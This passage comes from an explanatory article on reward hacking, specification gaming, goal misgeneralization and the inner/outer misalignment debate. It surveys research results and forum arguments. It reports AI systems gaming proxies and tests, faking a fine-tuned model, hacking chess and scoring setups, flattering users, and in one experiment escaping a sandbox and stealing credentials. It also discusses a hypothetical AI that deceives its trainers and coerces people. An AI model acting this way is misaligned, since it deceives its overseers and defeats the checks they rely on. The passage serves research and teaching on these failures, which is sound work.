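In the remaining four cases, the flaw did no comparable harm. One Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points for passing checkpoints, but some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, so it survived without flying anywhere. The other Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, isn't among the five failures either, but the true reward eventually fell when the agent trained for longer.

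The failures also depend on what the researchers chose as the true reward. The insulin agent's proxy measured the patient's health risk, and larger networks lowered that risk. The true reward fell because the extra insulin, at $0.32 a unit, cost more than the emergency visits it prevented, at $1,350 each. Someone who cares more about health than cost would call this a success. Similarly, the COVID-19 agent imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but Pan and colleagues counted this policy as a failure because they judged it politically damaging.

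### What later work confirmed and revised

The basic finding held up when Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) returned to the traffic, COVID-19 and insulin tasks in *Correlated Proxies*. In the insulin task, they swapped the roles of the two rewards, so that health was the true reward and the proxy favoured cheap treatment. For each task, they chose a base policy, an ordinary way of behaving such as a standard model of human driving. They then trained agents on the proxy, either freely or with a penalty for straying from the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin. Values closer to zero are better.

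| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with the best penalty tried | Trained on true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID-19 | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Agents trained on the proxy without a penalty did far worse than the base policy, but agents trained on the same proxy with the right penalty did better than it. The flaw in the proxy was therefore not enough to produce gaming. However, Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty using the true reward, which designers usually can't measure.

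Laidlaw and colleagues also consider the 2022 definition "clearly too restrictive", because almost no realistic proxy could be unhackable. In their own definition, a proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations that the base policy encounters. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy, and the proxy is hackable if an *optimal* policy for it reward hacks. Suppose the boat's base policy usually stops halfway and sometimes finishes. With B = 55, the proxy is not hackable, because the optimal boat finishes every time. But the boat stuck in the lagoon is reward hacking, because it has a lower true reward than the base policy.

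Karwowski, Bai and colleagues later tested how common the damage is. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), they optimized proxies with increasing strength in small artificial environments such as grids and randomly generated worlds. The true reward first rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, a pattern they call "common (albeit not universal)". They generated the proxies by blending pairs of random reward functions, so the figure doesn't estimate how often a carefully designed reward would fail. It also leaves out cases where the true reward fell from the start.

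Their geometric explanation helps account for the sudden shifts. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies. A reward function is a direction, and the best policy is the corner furthest in that direction. If the proxy and the true reward point in nearly the same direction, the same corner is best for both. As the angle between them grows, the optimum stays at that corner until a critical point, where it jumps to a different one. In the boat race, the optimum jumps from finishing to circling as B falls below 50.

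*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists several courses the true reward can take, including steady improvement and a decline followed by a recovery. A proxy that differs from the true reward only by a constant, for example, does no damage, because it ranks outputs in the same order.

Language model training has also failed suddenly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run whose reward gave separate points for searching, for citations that looked well grounded and for correct formatting. By step 1,000 the reward was about 0.50, but the share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1,302. The developers suspected that a limit on answer length was the cause and doubled it, but training collapsed again.

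The evidence is much less consistent on whether more capable agents game more, as Pan and colleagues expected they would without countermeasures. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, both optimized against the same reward model, with a separate "gold" reward model serving as the true reward. The larger model gained less from the training, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both. *SpecBench* (2026) found that stronger coding agents have smaller gaps between their results on visible and hidden tests, though even the strongest have some gap.

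The boat race suggests why the results differ. With B = 5, a weak learner finishes the race and a stronger one finds the lagoon, so greater capability makes the outcome worse. Greater capability improves the outcome when B = 55, because a weak learner may get stuck in the lagoon while a stronger one learns that finishing earns more reward. The effect of capability depends on whether the intended behaviour earns more reward than the loophole, and on whether the agent can carry out the intended behaviour.

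A reward with a loophole need not lead to lasting gaming as long as legitimate solutions earn enough reward. An experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports this. During training, small language models solved problems legitimately for a period, after which some of them returned to hacking. When the researchers made the problems easier, Phi-4-mini-instruct kept solving them and never returned to hacking, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which solved fewer problems correctly, still did. The researchers then capped the number of correct solutions that could influence each training update. The lower the cap, the sooner both models returned to hacking.

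A reward that looks more accurate may also be worse to train on. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, then trained other models to write stories that these judges preferred. Judges that reasoned before judging agreed more often with a larger reference judge on a fixed set of human-written stories. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the writer models reached a higher peak rating from the reference judge when trained with judges that answered immediately. In one comparison, the writer trained with a reasoning judge peaked at a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning may not be the cause. Still, agreement on a fixed set of stories was a poor predictor of the results once the writers began producing new ones.

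*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies the 2022 definition by Skalse and colleagues only to the policies that a model passes through in a single training run. It studies models that earn reward whenever an automatic checker accepts their answer. Under this narrower definition, a run involves reward hacking if acceptance rises at some point while correctness falls, even if correctness later recovers. Suppose that out of 100 answers, the checker at first accepts 45 correct and 5 wrong ones, and later 55 correct and 15 wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong has more than doubled, but this is not reward hacking under the narrower definition, because correctness has also risen. A boat that moves from stopping halfway to circling and then to finishing does hack its reward for part of its training, even though it ends up doing what the designers want.

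### Which implications hold?

Whether gaming proves that a reward was not outer aligned depends on what "outer aligned" means. In the table, an agent counts as gaming its reward if it settles on one behaviour when people would prefer another available behaviour that earns less reward.

| Meaning of "outer aligned" | Does gaming prove that the reward is not outer aligned? | Does a reward that is not outer aligned always lead to gaming? |
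| --- | --- | --- |
| Every top scorer is trying to do what people want | No (B = 55) | No (B = 5) |
| The reward ranks all available policies as people would | Yes | No |
| The reward is unhackable on the available policies | Yes | No |
| The optimal policy is at least as good as a base policy | No (B = 55) | No (B = 5) |

The last column contains only "no" because a reward can't make an agent find a loophole. Even a perfect optimizer would not always game a flawed reward. With B = 50, finishing and circling both earn 60 points, so it could do either.

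Under Hubinger's definition, if a reward is outer aligned at optimum and the agent reaches the optimum, the agent is trying to do what people want. So if an agent games its reward and has the highest possible score, the reward is not outer aligned at optimum. If the agent falls short of the highest score, its gaming doesn't show whether the reward is outer aligned at optimum. To find out, the designers would have to work out what the intended behaviour would have earned, which is 15 points if B = 5 or 65 if B = 55.

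If outer alignment means ranking policies correctly, a reward that an agent games must be flawed, because it scores the agent's behaviour above a better one. This matches how Wang and colleagues define misspecification. But the theorem on stochastic policies implies that practically every proxy is flawed in this sense, including those no agent has gamed, so finding such a flaw provides little information.

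A reward can also be unhackable without being outer aligned at optimum, or the reverse. With B = 55, the boat's reward is outer aligned at optimum but hackable. A reward that gives every boat 10 points whatever it does is unhackable, since no change of policy can raise it, but it is not outer aligned at optimum, because a circling boat gets the top score. A reward that ranks every policy as people would has both properties, at least if the policies people rank highest count as trying to do what people want.

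All of this assumes that the agent trains in the world where people will use it. Suppose that B = 55, but a bug in the training simulator makes the lagoon's targets reappear twice as fast as they really do. Circling then earns 120 points in the simulator, so a perfect optimizer learns to circle, although finishing would earn more in the real race. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a simulated world "exploitable" when it reverses the real order of two policies in this way. It also proves that for any such reversal, some faulty reward would put the same two policies in the wrong order in the real world. Designers therefore can't tell from the reversal alone whether the reward or the simulator is wrong. This boat has gamed a sound reward if outer alignment concerns only the reward function, but if outer alignment also covers the environment, as in Hubinger's wider usage, the objective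 was flawed.

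## Is bad behaviour the fault of the objective or of what the system learned?

The boat in CoastRunners circles because the scoring rule rewards circling. The standard example of a failure with no such flaw in the reward comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game to test whether agents can cope with levels they have never seen. The agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past stationary and moving obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. It dies if it hits an obstacle, and it earns reward only by collecting the coin.

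### The coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on game levels where a coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. Once they were good at reaching it, the researchers moved the coin to a random spot in each level and tested the agents without further training. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they mostly ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

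The reward function was not at fault. The designers wanted the agent to get the coin, and the function rewarded only that, both in training and in the test. An agent that ran past the coin got no points. But in the training levels the coin was at the right-hand end, so the rewards did not favour going for the coin over going right. Going right was apparently easier to learn. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agents did much better.

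*CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) reports a similar test with an agent that had trained on 100,000 levels. With the coin in random places, the agent got it in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% that a baseline agent managed. The agent picked up coins that lay in its way but didn't seek out the others. Its small advantage may have come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

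Both "go right" and "go to the wall" fit the training levels. To find out which goal the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that it could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept going every time. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates just before the wall. The agent therefore acted as if its goal was to go right, while its critic predicted reward for reaching the wall, and both goals were wrong.

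Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralization. It occurs when an agent still acts capably in a new environment but gets low reward, apparently because it is optimizing something other than its training reward. If the agent just gets stuck or flails, that is a capability failure.

The word "capably" needs a definition that does not depend on the training reward, since the agent is failing to earn that. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the agent's path τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some goal R, and the probability of the path on this explanation is an average over possible goals:

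p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R),

where η(R) is how plausible each goal was beforehand. The other explanation is that the system follows a rule without aiming at anything, which gives a probability p_dev(τ). A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if its test reward is low and p_agt(τ) is on average larger than p_dev(τ).

A test in a small grid world scored each explanation by −log p, so lower numbers mean a better explanation. For a policy that walked to where the goal had been in training, pursuing a goal scored 14.1 and following a rule scored 30. For a policy that got stuck, the scores were 72 and 69, respectively. The method is hard to use in much larger environments because the calculations quickly become intractable and nobody has a good list of plausible goals.

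Shah and colleagues later broadened the definition to cover any learning system, including language models. They also required the system to be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, meaning roughly that a little extra tuning should be enough to get it to do so.

The distinction between the two kinds of failure affects what developers should do. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting the results of its actions. Better predictions would probably make it more competent in new situations. But if it is planning towards the wrong goal, better predictions could make the results worse.

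Langosco and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralization from reward misspecification by whether the unintended behaviour scores well on the reward used in training. It does when the reward is misspecified, but in CoinRun, an example of goal misgeneralization, the agent scores poorly.

This test works for CoinRun, but its result depends heavily on the reward function's code. Suppose the programmers had rewarded the agent for reaching the right-hand end of the level. In the training levels, the agent would have received reward at practically the same moments, so training could have produced the same agent, which would have run past the same coins. But it would now receive high reward in the test levels, so the failure would count as reward misspecification. The two cases differ only in how the reward function treats levels that the agent never saw in training.

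In another of the experiments, it is unclear whether the fault lies with the objective or with what the system learned, even to someone who can read the code. Agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization *if* the agent is meant to collect lines and not gems. The training mazes did not establish whether the agent was meant to pursue the colour or the shape.

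### A quiz about pull requests

In January 2023 Rohin Shah, first author on the 2022 goal misgeneralization paper, described a quiz he had given to more than ten full-time alignment researchers. It has two versions of one story, and the researchers had to say whether each was a case of outer or inner misalignment.

In the short version, developers train an AI system to write pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. Programmers merge the pull requests they judge useful, and the system gets a reward for each merge. During training, their judgments are always correct. After deployment, the system builds "human farms", where it forces people to spend all day merging pull requests that add useless print statements.

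In the long version, the system has also noticed that it is in training. It writes useful pull requests to trick people into thinking it is helpful, while already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

Most of the researchers called the short version outer misalignment, and almost all of them called the long version inner misalignment. But the long version only adds information to the short one. If the long version is clearly inner misalignment, the short version can't clearly be outer misalignment, because the system in it may also have been deceiving its trainers all along.

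Shah concluded that most researchers' intuitive judgements about the two terms are confused. The survey was small and informal, and people changed their minds quickly once they discussed it, so it is better evidence of snap judgements than of considered ones. Still, the 2022 paper had presented a very similar story, in which an AI steals billions of dollars to bribe people into clicking "merge", as goal misgeneralization.

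### By objective, feedback or root cause

Shah then tried three ways of making the distinction precise. One compares objectives, as the 2022 paper does. A failure is outer if the blueprint differs from the wishes, and inner if the behaviour differs from the blueprint.

Whether the failure in the quiz is inner or outer depends on what the blueprint was. If it was how well a pull request implements the feature, as a programmer judges it, the useless print statements do badly and the failure is inner. If it was the probability that a programmer merges the request, the system does extremely well, because the prisoners on the farms merge everything, and the failure is outer. Both descriptions led to the same rewards during training, so choosing between them means deciding what reward the system *would* have received in a situation that never came up. CoinRun avoids this problem because a program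 computes a definite reward wherever the coin is.

One commenter objected that we often do know what the reward would have been, since we can run the reward model or ask the people who supplied the labels. But the commenter thought this made sorting failures by objective seem like a worse idea, because a reward that nobody gave had no effect on the trained system and so is an odd explanation for what the system did. Shah agreed, pointing out that a developer who corrected the reward function only for situations outside the training data would end up with the same system.

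The second approach, sorting by feedback, avoids such hypothetical situations. A failure is outer if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system generalized poorly from it. This distinction matches the available fixes fairly well, since developers can correct bad feedback and can address poor generalization by varying the training data.

However, the answer depends on what counts as good feedback. If it means rewarding good outputs and not bad ones, both versions of the quiz describe inner failures, because the programmers only ever approved useful pull requests. But a stricter standard could also require the system to produce good outputs for good reasons. By that standard, the long version describes an outer failure, because the programmers gave bad feedback when they rewarded pull requests that the system wrote to trick them. The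 short version is ambiguous because it doesn't mention the system's reasons.

Real training data nearly always contains some mistakes, and Shah did not think there was a clear point at which bad feedback turns an inner failure into an outer one. Another commenter pointed out that a system might cause a catastrophe during training, when there is no new situation for it to generalize to. Shah proposed choosing a moment, such as when the system starts to carry out its plan, and counting everything before it as training and everything after it as the test.

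The remaining approach is to look for the root cause and decide whether incorrect rewards or the way the system generalized was mainly to blame for a failure. Shah thought this was an improvement for informal reasoning but hard to make precise, because many failures don't have a single root cause. In the quiz, the system never received a reward or a penalty for coercing anyone. The lack of a reward suggests that generalization was to blame, while the lack of a penalty suggests that the rewards were. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly notes that developers can both specify a goal imperfectly and get a system that generalizes badly from it.

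| Way of sorting | What one has to choose | Short version | Long version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By objective | The blueprint is a programmer's judgement of the feature | Inner | Inner |
| By objective | The blueprint is the chance that someone merges the request | Outer | Outer |
| By feedback | Good feedback rewards good outputs | Inner | Inner |
| By feedback | Good feedback rewards good outputs with good reasons behind them | Ambiguous | Outer |
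| By root cause | Which cause was the main one | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |

The most common pair of answers was "outer" for the short version and "inner" for the long one, which none of the first four rows matches. Shah guessed that people say "outer" when a story is about the training process and "inner" when it is about the system's reasoning, although most serious failures would involve both. People may also reserve "inner" for deliberate deception.

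More charitably, the researchers may have been estimating probabilities. Someone who hears only the short version may think the system was probably not deceiving anyone and call the case an outer alignment failure, then change their answer when they learn that it was deceiving someone. Shah doubted that many people had reasoned this way, but at least one reader said they had.

### Ngo's attempts to repair the distinction

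In *Outer vs inner misalignment*, Ngo had already tried several ways of distinguishing the two, which he called framings. The first is based on behaviour. If a trained policy behaves competently but undesirably in a test environment, the failure is outer when the original reward function gives that behaviour high reward, and inner when it gives low reward. Langosco and colleagues use much the same test.

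One reader asked what "competently" could mean here, since it can't mean getting high reward or doing what people want. Another suggested that behaviour is competent if it would earn high reward under some *reasonable* reward function, which is close to what p_agt measures.

Ngo pointed out that this framing requires people to apply the original reward function in the new environment. That is easy enough when a Go program trains against computers and then plays a person. It is much harder when a system moves from simulations to the real world, where even the people who gave the original evaluations may see many reasonable ways to extend the reward function.

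He therefore suggested classifying failures by their cause, by measuring how much the training rewards would have to change to prevent the misbehaviour. A failure is clearly outer if correcting a few pieces of training data would have been enough, and clearly inner if the system had such a strong tendency to misbehave that changing the rewards would hardly have helped. By this standard CoinRun still looks like an inner failure. The fix was to change the levels, and it's hard to see how a different reward for the same behaviour in the same levels could have taught the agent to tell the coin from the end of the level.

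Whether a failure counts as inner or outer also depends on which rewards are possible, so the same failure can change category as tools improve. Developers currently reward what a system does, but they might one day reward or penalize activity inside the network. If that works, some failures that now look inner will count as outer, because the rewards failed to penalize the right internal activity. Ngo regarded this as an advantage, because a failure is easier to see and fix once it is outer.

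Ngo prefers to frame the question in terms of what the system is trying to achieve. He defines a policy's goals as internal representations of outcomes that closely track how much the policy values those outcomes. A goal is final if the policy values the outcome for its own sake. A policy is misaligned if its final goals correlate poorly with what people want, and the failure is outer to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. A policy without goals is neither aligned nor misaligned. There is some evidence that networks represent outcomes. For example, DeepMind found neurons in an agent playing the shooter game Quake III that became active when a teammate was holding a flag. But nobody knew how such representations influenced the agent's choices.

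A last framing, from Ngo, covers systems that keep learning after deployment. He calls a catastrophe an online outer failure if better feedback could have corrected the system quickly enough to prevent it. He does not say whether the correction may take 10 training updates or 100,000, and he argues that a spectrum is useful even without a boundary.

Ngo put reward tampering in a third category, "tampering failures", because neither of the other two seemed right. If a system hacks the computer that calculates its reward, it receives a high reward, but an untouched version of the reward function might have given it very little. He added that manipulating human supervisors could also count as tampering, though for most purposes he would treat it like any other misbehaviour. The human farms might then belong in the third category, since the system has taken control of the people whose clicks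 supply its reward.

### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Steven Byrnes defends the distinction under one condition. In *The Technical Alignment Problem* (revised January 2026), part of a series on AI that learns somewhat like brains do, he defines outer alignment as a match between the designer's intentions and the reward function, and inner alignment as a match between the reward function and the learned value function, which estimates how much reward a plan will bring. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the system does and on the state of the world, not on what the system is thinking. Almost all rewards in reinforcement learning are behaviorist.

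With such a reward, a simple test for outer misalignment is whether the system was ever rewarded in training for doing something its designers did not want. Commenting on the quiz, Byrnes said that this happens in neither version, so both are cases of inner misalignment. Shah pointed out that this test is his own method of sorting by feedback, with good feedback defined by actions alone.

Designers can use Byrnes's test to decide whether to change the reward. If the reward already goes to the intended behaviour and nothing else, switching to a different behaviour-based reward would only introduce errors, so they should work on something else, such as the training environment. In CoinRun, for example, the reward was already correct, and moving some of the coins during training helped.

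But Byrnes doesn't recommend behaviorist rewards, the case where the distinction is clearest. He thinks using them to train a brain-like general intelligence would lead to "egregiously misaligned" systems, and he would like rewards to depend partly on what a system is thinking. With such rewards, he says, problems can't always be divided into inner and outer. Suppose a monitor reads the system's plans during training and is supposed to penalize deceptive ones. If it misses the plan to build human farms, the reward was wrong, but the system had also learned the plan.

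Byrnes gives another reason not to treat the two problems separately. If a system's value function predicts reward perfectly, it will give a very high value to a plan for hacking the reward. Otherwise, the system is inner misaligned by definition. An update that teaches the system how rewarding such a hack would be makes it more inner aligned, but Byrnes would still want to prevent that update.

*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) likens training that shapes a system's desires too little to inner misalignment, and training that shapes them too much to outer misalignment. If so, more training on a flawed reward could fix inner misalignment by causing outer misalignment.

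### Are some inner failures really outer ones?

John Wentworth's 2020 post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argued that researchers had misclassified many outer alignment failures as inner ones. His example is human evolution, with reproductive success as the objective. A desire for birth control lowers reproductive success today, but it did no harm in the ancestral environment, where there were no birth control pills, so natural selection did not select against it. Wentworth calls this an outer failure because reproductive success in the ancestral environment was a poor proxy for reproductive success in the modern one. He counts masturbation as an inner failure because it was possible in the ancestral environment and presumably lowered reproductive success a little, so a more thorough process of selection would have removed it.

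Suppose training produces a policy that does something terrible after deployment. If no other policy would have earned more reward in training, the training objective gives its top score to a terrible policy, which is an outer failure. If some other policy would have earned more, the training algorithm failed to find it, and the problem is imperfect optimization. By this argument, the long version in the quiz is an outer failure as long as the deceptive system got the highest possible reward in training, although almost all of the researchers called it inner.

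In the comments, Ngo objected that by this standard nearly every problem that first appears after deployment would be an outer alignment problem, since no training environment contains every situation a system will meet. He also thought the standard conflicted with how other people used the terms, since they had introduced "inner alignment" partly to describe systems that do well in training and badly elsewhere. Hubinger replied that his definition concerns only the objective and assumes that the data covers deployment as well as training. A deceptive system has to misbehave on some of that data, so it would not get a perfect score, and Hubinger therefore always counts deception as an inner alignment failure.

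Wentworth then added an update to the post. He now thought the others were using "inner alignment failure" for any error of generalization, whether or not the trained system was an optimizer, and were leaving such errors out of "outer alignment". He accepted that this was a reasonable way to divide things up, though he found the names misleading. In these terms, his argument becomes:

outer alignment + no generalization error + full optimization → alignment

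The disagreement was mostly about whether the choice of training situations is part of the objective. Wentworth had included it, while Ngo and Hubinger had not. The same question comes up with a narrow question-answering system that kidnaps people and forces them to ask easy questions. A reward for correct answers looks right for the task, so the kidnapping seems to be a failure of generalization. But a reward function that penalized kidnapping might have prevented it. One writer on the forum suggested deciding in advance which faults belong to the reward function and which to the training process. That would settle the labels within a project, but two projects could still label the same failure differently.

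### The chisel and the statue

Turner's objection goes further, because he doubts that the reward function should match the intended goal at all. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he compares a loss function to a chisel. The loss function changes the network step by step during training, and it does not have to resemble the intended result any more than a chisel has to look like the statue.

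Dog training works in a similar way. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may begin by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. Lifted paws are not the trainer's goal, but rewarding them helps the dog learn to stand. If we judged the treats by whether they represented the trainer's real goal, we would have to call a successful method misaligned.

Turner also thinks it would be a mistake to build a system that cares about its evaluations. Suppose people want diamonds, and train a system to seek plans that a grader expects to produce many diamonds. If training fully achieves inner alignment with this outer objective, the system cares about the grader's output and not about diamonds. It then has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader, and Turner is 95% confident that such plans will exist for any grader.

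Turner uses humans as evidence that there is another way. Human brains have reward circuits that respond to things like sugar, but people don't devote their lives to triggering them, and a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends certainly isn't doing that. In the language of inner and outer alignment, Turner says, human values are inner alignment failures, and they are the only human-compatible values we have ever seen arise.

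This comparison is suggestive, but it gives little guidance on how to train a machine. Turner admits that a precise theory of how training shapes a network may not arrive in time. He also accepts that for a game like chess, with a clear and checkable result, developers may as well reward winning and not worry about the details. His argument is therefore stronger against treating outer and inner alignment as a requirement for safe AI than against using the terms to roughly describe simple systems.

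He points out that a network has no access to its reward function, and that only the rewards the function actually produces can change the network. If someone overwrote the function between two training updates and restored it before the second, the trained network would be the same. So in the quiz, the rewards the system would have received for the human farms can't have caused it to build them.

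Hubinger, who helped coin the terms, partly agrees. In a passage that Turner quotes, he says that "our biggest mistake in formulating that terminology" was to assume one approach, in which developers first find an aligned loss function and then train a model to pursue it.

### Plans and labels

Shah proposed treating "outer" and "inner" as one way of structuring a plan, rather than as labels for failures. Developers would first decide what counts as good feedback and build a process that provides it. They would then look for new situations in which the system would behave badly and correct it, for instance by adding those situations to its training. Providing good feedback is roughly outer alignment, and dealing with new situations is roughly inner alignment.

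The match is loose. If good feedback means rewarding good actions only when the system has good reasons for them, then checking whether the system is deceptive is part of the feedback process, though most people would have called that an inner problem. Shah would rather avoid the terms "outer" and "inner" even in plans, and talk about the quality of the feedback, the range of training data, and what the system knows that its overseers don't.

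Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, took a similar view in an interview that Turner quotes. He didn't think one could generally look at a system and say which part was outer alignment and which was inner. He mostly used the terms for a two-step strategy of finding a good objective and then building a system that adopts it. A team with a different strategy may take neither step. For example, it might try to contain a system that has the wrong goals, which would make inner misalignment less dangerous without fixing it.

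Shah still regarded CoastRunners as a clear case of specification gaming and CoinRun as a clear case of goal misgeneralization. In both games, people know what the designers wanted, a program computes the reward, and anyone can watch what the agent does. The boat is gaming its specification because it scores well without racing properly, while the CoinRun agent is not, because it scores badly. People can make both judgements without explaining why training produced these agents.

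Calling behaviour "outer misalignment" requires knowing more than calling it specification gaming does. If the term describes the cause of the behaviour, an observer has to show that better rewards would have led to better behaviour. If it describes the objective, the observer has to know how the objective applies to what happened, including in situations where nobody ever gave a reward. An observer can therefore see that a boat is gaming its score before knowing whether the fault lies in the score or in the training algorithm, which may have missed a higher-scoring route to the finish.

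However, we can only tell whether behaviour is "specification gaming" if we know what the specification is. In the pull-request story, the farms game the specification if it is to get requests merged, but not if it is to write requests that a programmer who is free to refuse them would find useful. We can't tell from the story which it was, so this label has the same problem as the other two.

A real case from the 2022 paper shows what evidence each label would need. OpenAI trained the language model InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice when someone asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues speculated that its training had included few harmful questions, so it had learned to be informative whatever the question. That would be goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated its answers had instructions to put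 helpfulness first, and may have preferred answers like this one. If so, the reward favoured the answer, and specification gaming would be a reasonable label. To blame the reward for the answer, one would also have to show that those ratings led the model to give it. One of the model's developers guessed that raters had been inconsistent on such questions, with only some preferring the harmful answer, and Shah and colleagues left the case open.

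## Can a model game a task description it was never trained on?

A language model can attempt a new task from a written description, without further training. The description often includes a measure of success, such as tests that a program has to pass. This gives the model a second specification to game, separate from its training reward. The boat in CoastRunners had only the game's score to exploit, whereas a model repairing a program has a prompt and a set of tests, and its training reward may have been for something else.

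In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Palisade Research instructed language models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and two of those in the study, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, often hacked the test by default. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. The researchers didn't train the models or analyse how their developers had trained them, so the results show that models gamed an instruction to win, but not whether any training reward had favoured this.

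The evaluation organisation METR reports similar behaviour in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). Models from several developers exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the setup of its tasks. They seemed to understand what users wanted, since they disavowed such strategies when asked. In an earlier METR test, o1-preview had to speed up a fine-tuning script without changing what the script did. After a few failed attempts, it rewrote the script to copy an existing model and add random noise to the copy's parameters, which made the copy look fine-tuned.

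### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026), a post on LessWrong, argues that people use "reward hacking" for two different phenomena, and that "specification gaming" has the same problem. In *misspecified-reward exploitation*, a model in reinforcement learning learns to earn high reward through a strategy its developers would have preferred not to reward. In *task gaming*, a model cheats or takes shortcuts on a task described to it in a prompt.

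Exploitation involves three things: the model M at some stage of its training, the reward function R that trained it, and a "true" reward R′ that expresses what the developers wanted, as far as anyone can define one. M must score well on R but not on R′, which we can't establish from M's behaviour alone. For example, flattering users is exploitation if the reward function favoured flattery against the developers' wishes, but not if it penalized flattery and the model picked up the habit elsewhere.

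Task gaming is a behaviour, so an observer can recognize it from the prompt and the response. In one of the post's examples, a user asks for a haiku about nature and mentions that it will be scored on its syllables and number of nature-related words. The first line of the model's haiku is "tree" repeated five times, and the last is "leaf" repeated five times. The haiku has the right number of syllables and every word is about nature, but it barely works as a poem.

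In both exploitation and task gaming, a model does well on a proxy but poorly at what someone actually intended. Exploitation involves the training reward and the developers' intention, while task gaming involves the user's intention and a measure the model has information about, such as a set of tests. The model need not have trained on that measure, so the post warns against assuming that a model that cheats must have learned to do so from a faulty reward.

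### Four combinations

The two phenomena can occur together or separately:

| | The model games its task description | The model doesn't game a task description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It exploits a faulty training reward | It tampers with tests after earning reward for passing them | It flatters users after training on ratings that favour flattery |
| It doesn't exploit a faulty training reward | It cheats after training on honest answers, or on documents about cheating | It works honestly, or fails in some other way |

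They occur together when the tests in a model's prompt also determine its reward. Anthropic published a study of this in November 2025, using coding environments from its production training. One hack was to alter an object so that it counted as equal to whatever a test compared it with, including the right answer. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) summarizes the study as finding that models that learned to hack also became much more likely to deceive, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

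A larger experiment followed in August 2026. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus models on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable. The model learned the hacks. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it also broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. The checkpoint the researchers started from never made an unauthorized attack.

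In this case, the training rewards were certainly faulty, since the researchers chose the environments for that reason. The model also gamed tasks it had not trained on. But the comparison with the starting checkpoint doesn't by itself separate the effect of the hacks from that of a large amount of extra reinforcement learning. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a "plausible risk factor" for such attacks. In tests without a clear grader, the same model appeared aligned.

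A model can also exploit a faulty reward without gaming any task description. Suppose developers train a preference model (a reward model fitted to people's choices) that scores flattery higher than they intended. A language model trained against it can become sycophantic in ordinary conversations where nobody has set a test. Rogero describes another case, in which several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built a reward model to encourage a "Nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned such creatures. The models learned to mention them as a habit, not as a way to game a user's request, and OpenAI then used some of those outputs to fine-tune new models.

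Neither phenomenon occurs when a model does honest work under a sound reward, and some failures also involve neither. The CoinRun agent earned no reward for running past the coin. Gopher had a task description in its prompt, but asking the needless question "What's 6?" did not help it score well on anything.

### Cheating without a faulty reward

The most disputed case is a model that games a task even though its training reward did not favour cheating. Researchers deliberately produced this in two experiments in 2025.

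Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tried to make a model cheat more by training it only on honest answers. They gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. For example, a test might expect 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. A program could pass every test only by treating the faulty case as an exception. The experiment had four steps:

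1. The researchers added an instruction to pass the tests even if this meant writing special cases for the incorrect ones. With this instruction, the model cheated 28% of the time.
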